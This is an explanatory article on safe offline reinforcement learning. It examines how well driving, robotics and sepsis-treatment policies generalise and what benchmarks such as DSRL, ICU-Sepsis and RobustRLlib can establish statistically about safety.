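Adding copies and using the consistency loss both worked well with expert data. With worse data, adding copies left a large shortfall that the consistency loss mostly removed. The consistency loss worked less well when applied to the network's internal features instead of its output, because the last layer could still break the symmetry. A second algorithm, CQL, gave similar results.

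This method requires someone to know the symmetry in advance. Rotating a street map is safe enough, but reflecting it would put the car on the wrong side of the road. An incorrect symmetry would train the policy to behave consistently in situations that require different actions.

### What the proofs exclude

The symmetry assumption excludes many of the changes that make driving dangerous. The same braking produces a different result on an icy road or in a car carrying an extra half-tonne, so neither case is a rotated copy of driving on a dry road with a normal load. The proofs also assume that training and test contexts come from the same distribution and that the policy is already optimal in training.

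The theorems also assume an infinitely wide network. This makes training simple enough to analyse, but real networks have finite width, so the theorems guarantee nothing about them. The arm experiments suggest that the conclusions can still hold at finite width, but they cover only one task with two joints.

The theorems' most important omission for safety is the cost limit. They require only that actions be ranked correctly, but a cost critic can rank actions correctly and still be wrong about which ones meet a limit. Symmetric pessimism about cost could therefore transfer perfectly and still produce a car that hardly moves. A cost critic needs the right structure, and its estimates must also be reasonably close to the true costs.

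*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, without relying on this kind of symmetry, that pessimistic algorithms can find a near-optimal policy for unseen environments. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that its setting is different, because every episode starts in the same state and the policy cannot observe the context, which affects both rewards and transitions. A car with no ice sensor would be an example. The guarantee concerns reward, however, so a policy can be the best available compromise between dry and icy roads and still be unsafe on ice.

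### Generated roads and the DSRL driving tasks

Researchers can test safety in new environments with MetaDrive, the driving simulator in DSRL. It builds road networks from pieces such as straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts, then adds other vehicles at a chosen density. A number called a random seed fixes the random choices, so the same settings and seed reproduce the same scene. Researchers can therefore collect data on some seeds and test on others, much as Procgen studies reserve levels for testing.

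DSRL's documentation does not specify whether the test maps differ from the maps used to collect the data. It also tells users to install a separate copy of MetaDrive, so readers cannot infer the answer from the original simulator's default settings.

Each policy drives only in its own task, so even if the test maps are new, a good score would show only that the policy can handle more roads of a familiar kind. If they are not new, it would show even less. Without knowing whether the maps are new, we can't take DSRL's driving scores as evidence that a policy stays safe on unseen maps.

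### A driving test in denser traffic

Lin and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They collected 2,000 drives (about 400,000 steps) on six types of road in MetaDrive. As in DSRL's driving data, the Intelligent Driver Model controlled the recorded car, sometimes aggressively. The main difficulty in one experiment was learning from this imperfect driving, while the other also made the test traffic 1.5 times as dense as the training traffic.

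Colliding or leaving the lane added 1 to the drive's cost and ended the drive. Each step above 40 km/h added 0.02 for every km/h over that speed. The cost limit was 1 per drive. A drive counted as a success if the car reached its destination within 1,000 steps without colliding or leaving the road.

FUSION is a sequence model like the Constrained Decision Transformer, with two additions. The first is a *world model*. The network learns to predict the future reward, the future cost and each part of the next state, as well as the driver's action. This lets it learn more from each record and encourages it to pick up which parts of a scene affect which others.

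The second addition trains the network to treat two states as similar if they have similar consequences. For states s₁ and s₂ and the policy's actions in them, the distance is

d = |r₁ − r₂| + λ|c₁ − c₂| + γW

where r and c are the immediate reward and cost, λ is the weight on cost, and W measures the difference between the predicted next states. This is a *bisimulation* distance. Suppose two scenes have rewards of 2 and 1.5, costs of 0 and 1, and W = 0.2. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the distance is 0.5 + 1 + 0.198, or about 1.7. Without the cost term it would be only 0.7, and the network might confuse a safe scene with a dangerous one.

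The policy's internal features are meant to leave out irrelevant details. A red lorry stopped outside a shop and a white van stopped by a field should produce nearly the same features if holding speed or braking has the same consequences in both scenes. The policy can then respond to a new combination of vehicle and background as it would to a familiar one.

FUSION also handles its cost budget more cautiously than the Constrained Decision Transformer during the drive. Both subtract each step's cost from the budget, but FUSION then uses its own prediction of future cost as the new target if that is lower. If the remaining budget is 1 and the prediction is 0.3, the target becomes 0.3, so the car does not aim to use up the rest of its budget.

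The comparison included four imitation methods. Safe BC copies only safe drives, while ICIL, BNN and GSA simplify the state in different ways. The results are averages over five random seeds:

| Method | Cost, imperfect data | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe BC | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |
| ICIL | 11.07 | 76% | 7.29 | 32% |
| BNN | 4.46 | 74% | 19.16 | 59% |
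| GSA | 13.18 | 34% | 11.88 | 3% |
| BEAR-Lag | 4.46 | 72% | 7.86 | 32% |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |

BCQ-Lag met the limit in the first experiment but exceeded it sixfold in denser traffic, where it also earned slightly more reward than FUSION. Meeting the limit in one set of conditions therefore did not guarantee meeting it in another. CPQ met the limit in denser traffic only because it stayed near the starting point, so its low cost does not show that its policy transferred successfully.

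FUSION was the only method that met the limit and usually reached the destination. Its average cost still rose by about 70 per cent, to just under the limit. Nearly a fifth of its drives in denser traffic failed. Some may have run out of time, but with an average cost of 0.90, every failed drive could have involved a collision or a departure from the road.

The cost figures also depend heavily on speeding. At 60 km/h, the car incurs a cost of 0.4 per step, so 25 such steps add as much cost as ten collisions. Because a collision or a departure from the lane ends the drive, those two events can add at most 2 to its cost, so any average above 2 must include speeding. An early crash can lower the total by ending the speeding, which may be why Safe BC had a lower cost in denser traffic although its success rate fell from 47 to 12 per cent. Separate collision rates would measure danger better.

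Lin and colleagues removed each part of FUSION in turn. In denser traffic, removing the bisimulation training raised the cost from 0.90 to 5.60 and cut the success rate to 8 per cent. Without the world model, the cost was 0.60 but the success rate was only 24 per cent. Bisimulation training, which judges similarity by consequences, seems to have been essential for safety, while the world model seems to have mainly helped the car reach its destination.

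It is unclear how new the test environments were, because the description of the experiment mentions only denser traffic, while the discussion of the results also refers to different types of road. The results do not include the cost in each road and traffic setting, so they cannot confirm that FUSION stayed within the cost limit in every context, as the formal goal requires. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing only in MetaDrive is a limitation. They also note that the bisimulation distance needs good predictions of what happens next, which require varied data.

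### Separating reward from danger

Yang, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Q-Supervised Contrastive Representation*, attribute many unfamiliar states to new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a robot can face 20 arrangements of its goal and 20 arrangements of nearby hazards, which make 400 combinations. A dataset with 100 of these combinations might include every goal and hazard arrangement, yet lack the other 300 combinations.

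The SDQC method learns one representation of the state for reward and another for cost. In the example, the robot would need to recognise 20 goal arrangements and 20 hazard arrangements instead of 400 complete scenes. If it has learned that a hazard on the left is dangerous, it should still recognise the danger when the goal is in a direction it has not seen before.

SDQC learns these representations by *contrastive learning*, which gives similar examples similar internal features and pushes different ones apart. It measures similarity by the critics' estimates of total future reward or cost, whereas FUSION's bisimulation distance compares immediate rewards, immediate costs and next states. The difference matters when two states reach the same total in different ways. For example, a reward of 2 now and nothing later has the same total, before discounting, as nothing now and 2 later, but a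 bisimulation distance would separate the two states.

Yang and colleagues prove that their method, SDQC, groups more states together than bisimulation does while preserving the optimal policy. SDQC also doesn't need to predict the next state. In practice, however, the grouping is only as good as the critic. If the critic underestimates the cost of approaching a hidden lorry, SDQC may group that approach with harmless ones.

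SDQC had almost no violations in more than half of the DSRL tasks, compared with a quarter for the best earlier algorithm. The abstract also reports better generalisation in unseen environments, but gives no figures and doesn't describe how those environments differed. The DSRL result is good evidence of safety in the benchmark's own environments, but readers can't assess the claim about new ones without those details.

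The reasoning behind the method applies best to new arrangements of familiar goals and hazards. It applies less well when the physics changes, because the same hazard at the same distance then poses a different risk.

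## What can a benchmark score establish about safety in deployment?

In DSRL, an algorithm counts as safe on a task if its normalised cost is at most 1 when averaged over cost limits, training runs and test episodes. An algorithm can therefore count as safe even if it violates the constraint at some cost limits, in some training runs or in some test episodes.

### Averages over cost limits

Suppose a policy has an average cost return of 30 whatever the limit is. SafetyGymnasium tasks use limits of 20, 40 and 80, so its normalised costs are:

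30/20 = 1.5, 30/40 = 0.75, 30/80 = 0.375

The benchmark divides a policy's cost by each of three limits and counts the policy as safe if the average ratio is below 1. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, a policy that always has a cost of 30 has ratios of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by half. With these limits, any policy whose cost is the same under every limit passes if that cost is below about 34. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, which the other two simulators use, the cost must be below about 17.

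The problem is most serious for methods meant to obey a new limit without retraining. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* trains one policy per dataset for each such method, tests it at all three limits and averages the results. A policy that did not respond to the limit could pass this test. Separate scores for each limit, or the worst of the three, would reveal this failure. Keswani and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single strict limit for each simulator.

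### Averages over episodes and training runs

If the limit on average cost is 10, a car that incurs zero cost on 18 of its 20 test drives and a cost of 90 on each of the other two counts as safe, because its average cost is 9.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, propose reporting the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, a form of *conditional value at risk*. They call a policy tail-safe only if this figure is within the limit. The car's figure is 90, so the car fails. This measure needs more test drives than the ordinary average, because the worst 10 per cent of 20 drives is only two drives.

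Results on DSRL suggest that episodes exceeding the cost limit are common. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) trained BC-Safe on 15 tasks. Its average cost met the limit on 12 of them, but about a quarter of its test episodes across all 15 exceeded the limit.

An average over training runs can also meet the cost limit when some of the policies are unsafe, as with FOCAL on CarGoal2. Haroon and Fleming trained five policies on PointCircle1 with their own method. The average cost was 21, below the limit of 25, but two of the policies averaged 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three averaged between 4.7 and 7.3. An operator who picked one of the five at random would have had a 40 per cent chance of deploying an unsafe policy. The size and quality of each policy's training selection were of little use in predicting which ones would fail.

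### What a few clean episodes can prove

A test with no violations can still be too short to rule out a substantial risk. If a policy violates the limit in a share p of episodes, and episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean episodes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 per cent. A policy that fails on one drive in eight would therefore be consistent with a perfect result. Solving for n gives the number of clean episodes needed for a chosen bound:

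n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Episodes without a violation | 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 180 | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even the violation rate in the last row might be too high for a large operator. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day would average ten violations a day. If any violation occurs during testing, more episodes are needed to establish the same bound. With one violation in 20 episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 22 per cent.

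Combining episodes from several training runs gives a tighter bound on the policies' average violation rate, but not on the rate of each policy. If three policies each complete 20 episodes without a violation, the bound on their average rate is 4.9 per cent, while the bound on each policy's rate, based on its own episodes, is still 14 per cent.

Proving that the average cost is below a limit can be harder still, because one rare episode may have an extremely high cost. Haroon and Fleming allowed for episode costs of up to 1,000 in their SafetyGymnasium tasks. With their statistical bound, even 100 episodes with zero cost would only show that the average is below about 71. They therefore ran 2,000 new episodes for each policy. This was enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence for each policy, that all five policies had an average cost within the limit on 10 of the 15 tasks. On CarButton2,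 the measured average was 18.4, but the highest upper bound among the five policies was 26.1, just over the limit of 25.

The longer test did not change any of the 15 verdicts from the original test, which used 100 episodes per policy. A moderate number of episodes may therefore be enough to judge whether the average cost is acceptable. Ruling out rare violations takes many more, so a benchmark that runs 20 episodes per policy can't do it.

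### Settings chosen by trial

These calculations apply to a finished policy. Producing one also involves choosing settings. The DSRL comparison chose them by running trial policies in the test simulator, to measure each algorithm's best performance.

Liu and colleagues tuned each algorithm in three stages. They first removed the cost limit and adjusted general settings until the algorithm could perform the task. They then set a cost limit of 40 and searched for the best safety settings. Finally, they tuned the settings specific to each algorithm.

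This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but a hospital or car company that has only records could not reproduce it. Trying 20 settings for 20 drives each would take 400 drives, many of them under unsafe policies.

Haroon and Fleming's experiments with CDT show how much such trials can help. On five BulletSafetyGym tasks with a cost limit of 10, CDT was unsafe on four when its target cost was also 10, but safe on all five when the target was 2. A user could discover this quickly with a simulator but would have to guess with only the dataset. Always choosing a low target would not solve the problem, because on eight SafetyGymnasium tasks none of the targets tested made CDT safe.

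Trials can also make a setting look safer than it is. Suppose 20 settings all produce policies with a true cost of 12, and each measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest measurement will average about 8.3, so the policy chosen for it will usually appear to meet a limit of 10. Retesting that policy on new episodes would correct the error, but the operator would still have needed the earlier trials.

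A better test is to fix the settings in advance. Haroon and Fleming developed their method on SafetyGymnasium and then applied it to the five BulletSafetyGym tasks without changing any settings. It met the limit on all five, but it performed very poorly on DroneRun, where its reward was 42, compared with 383 for plain imitation.

### Tests in the simulator that produced the data

DSRL tests each policy in the simulator that produced its data, so the tests share that simulator's assumptions about roads, vehicles and physics. More test episodes cannot correct a wrong assumption. Suppose 3,000 drives without a violation show that the violation rate in the simulator is below 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of real drives involve ice, which the simulator lacks, and the car violates the limit on every icy drive, its real violation rate will be at least 5 per cent, even though the bound is correct for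 the simulator.

Liu and colleagues also warn that DSRL's use of only three simulators could bias the development of algorithms. Researchers may keep ideas that raise scores in these simulators and discard others that would work better elsewhere. This overfitting can occur even if no policy has memorised its training data. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to contribute more datasets and test their algorithms in varied real-world conditions.

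### A guarantee about the training data

Haroon and Fleming's method, certified safety curation, provides a statistical guarantee before any policy runs. It does not need a recorded cost for every step. Instead, it needs someone to compare short clips and to judge whether some complete trajectories exceeded the cost limit. The method has four steps:

1. A network learns to score states from pairs of 30-step clips, each with a label for the safer clip. A trajectory's score is the average over its states.
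2. Someone labels 200 trajectories, drawn at random from the dataset, as within or over the cost limit.
3. The method takes the highest-scoring 15 per cent of all trajectories and uses the labels to test whether at most a quarter of them exceed the limit. If they pass, it tests larger selections until one fails.
4. A policy imitates the last selection that passed.

For example, suppose the dataset has 1,000 trajectories, so the first selection has 150, of which 30 are labelled. If 38 of the 150 were over the limit, just more than a quarter, the chance of finding four or fewer of them among the 30 would be about 7 per cent, and the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 16 per cent. The method allows a 10 per cent risk of error, so it certifies the selection if at most four of the labelled trajectories are over the limit. If the first selection fails, the method falls back on a cautious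 selection, which it reports as uncertified.

The method guarantees at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories exceed the limit. This guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning that it assumes no particular pattern of costs. It requires correct labels, a uniformly random sample, and scores and candidate selections that are fixed before sampling.

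A certificate can be unreliable where certificates are rare. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the random sampling on PointGoal2, only about 5 per cent of the samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the chance of a wrong certificate across all samples was still below 10 per cent. On PointGoal1, 65 per cent of the samples led to a certificate, and about 7 per cent of those certificates were wrong.

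The guarantee covers only the training data, so it makes no assumption about deployment. A policy trained on good data can still imitate it poorly. On Swimmer, 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories exceeded the limit, well below the permitted 25 per cent, but the resulting policies had an average cost of 58.9 against a limit of 20.

Haroon and Fleming give a bound that connects the two. The policy's expected cost can exceed that of the behaviour it imitates by up to

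2T²c_max ε

where T is the number of steps, c_max is the highest cost of one step and ε is the average imitation error. With T = 1,000, c_max = 1 and an error of one in ten thousand, the bound allows 200 extra units of cost. They consider it far too loose to certify a policy in practice.

They also calculated guarantees for the finished policies, using test episodes. These guarantees assume that each episode in deployment is independent and starts from the same distribution as the test episodes. With 90 per cent confidence, at most 22.4 per cent of episodes exceeded the limit on average across the 15 tasks, compared with 62.7 per cent for imitation of all the data. This stronger guarantee requires running the policy, so testing it on a real road would involve real violations.

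The method's policies met the average cost limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, but it issued certificates on only four. For those four, Haroon and Fleming also trained CDT on certified selections, and all 36 runs met the limit. When trained on the full data, CDT had exceeded the limit by about half on two of the tasks. Cleaner data can therefore help another algorithm, but on CarRun, one of three CDT runs still exceeded the limit after training on a certified selection.

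The benchmark's cost function supplied all the comparisons and labels in these experiments, so they do not show how accurately people would make the same judgements.

### Which comparisons can medical records support?

A benchmark can test a policy over thousands of episodes in the simulator that produced its data, but a hospital that has only patient records has no such simulator. It could build one from the records, but it would have to guess the outcomes of treatments that doctors rarely gave.

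*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) studies this problem in ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. It has 713 patient states and 25 possible treatments. The benchmark estimates the result of a treatment in a given state only if that combination appears more than 20 times in the records. Only about 13 per cent of combinations do.

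By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that a rarely recorded treatment has the average effect of the well-recorded treatments for the patient's state. Users can instead set the software to assume that the patient dies. This choice can greatly change a policy's score. When a policy chooses treatments at random, 78 per cent of patients survive under the first assumption and 1 per cent under the second.

Alif and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range. The lower end assumes that every rarely recorded treatment is fatal. The upper end assumes that such treatments are no better than the average of the well-recorded ones, a condition called *no hidden benefit*. A more cautious upper end drops this condition and assumes that every rarely recorded treatment saves the patient. These are the survival rates for five policies:

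| Policy | Rare treatments are fatal | Rare treatments are average | Rare treatments save the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-recorded treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, restricted to well-recorded treatments | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

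If the benchmark's estimates for well-recorded treatments are right, one policy is certainly better than another when its lowest possible value exceeds the other's highest. The first policy beats both versions of BCQ under every assumption. Restricted BCQ's value of 0.803 is above the unrestricted version's low of 0.802 but below its high of 0.838, so restricted BCQ is better only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit. Even the clinicians' policy has a wide range of possible values, because almost half of its patients would receive at least one rarely recorded treatment.

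Alif and colleagues trained policies with 20 methods on 50 simulated datasets and compared them in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair used rare treatments, the records alone were enough to settle only 6.6 per cent of the comparisons. Assuming that rare treatments had no hidden benefit raised the share to 46.3 per cent, but half of these additional results would no longer hold if rare treatments had about 9 per cent of their greatest possible hidden benefit.

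One test of the approach used a sepsis simulator whose true outcomes were known. With exact probabilities for the well-recorded treatments, all 152,237 comparisons that the ranges settled were correct. When those probabilities were estimated from simulated hospital records, 10.6 per cent were wrong. In another test, hiding whether patients had diabetes made 43.7 per cent wrong. The ranges account for missing treatments, but not for poor estimates or missing information about patients.

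ICU-Sepsis scores survival and has no separate cost limit, but similar reasoning could apply to driving. If a policy takes an unrecorded action on 2 per cent of its drives, and the worst possible drive has a cost of 1,000, those drives alone could add 20 to the average cost. The records could not then establish that the policy meets a limit of 10.

### Changed conditions and safety cost

Another approach is to change the simulator deliberately. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 algorithms, 12 of them offline, in 220 altered settings, half for online learning and half for offline learning. The changes included stronger or weaker gravity, different body sizes, weaker motors and wind.

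Algorithms designed for robustness scored higher on average than standard ones, but their advantage fell from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. Most robust offline methods performed much like the standard methods they extended. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may not cover enough of the altered conditions, and that the conservatism of offline methods may limit the gains from robust training.

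The 220-setting comparison measures task performance but not safety cost. A high score therefore shows that a robot can still do its job under different conditions, but the robot may do so by taking more risks.

Chen and colleagues measured safety cost in a separate experiment with five online methods. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer while limiting how far it strained its joints. The test conditions included friction, weights and delays beyond the training range. Two methods each reached 99.6 per cent on task performance. One trained in varied conditions without a safety constraint, and it exceeded the safety cost limit in every episode. The other, SPiDR, adds a penalty for uncertain safety outcomes, and it stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

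The two methods would look identical in a comparison based only on performance. Even SPiDR exceeded the limit in about one episode in six. The experiment did not include offline methods, so RobustRLlib does not show how well they would control cost in changed conditions.

### A test for each gap

Each kind of gap in a dataset needs its own test, and a good result on one does not replace the others.

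| What the data lack | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in familiar states | Calculate the best and worst results that unrecorded actions could have, as Alif and colleagues do | Errors in the estimates for recorded actions, and information missing from the recorded states |
| Whole states | Delete chosen states from the data, then measure cost when the policy reaches them | Hazards that nobody thought to delete, and rare hazards that seldom occur in a short test |
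| Trajectories that meet a new cost limit | Delete trajectories near or below the new limit, then test one trained policy at that limit without retraining | Failures at other limits, and rare expensive episodes if the test reports only average cost |
| The environment where the policy will operate | Change the roads, traffic or physics and measure both reward and cost | Changes outside the chosen set, and differences between the simulator and the real world |
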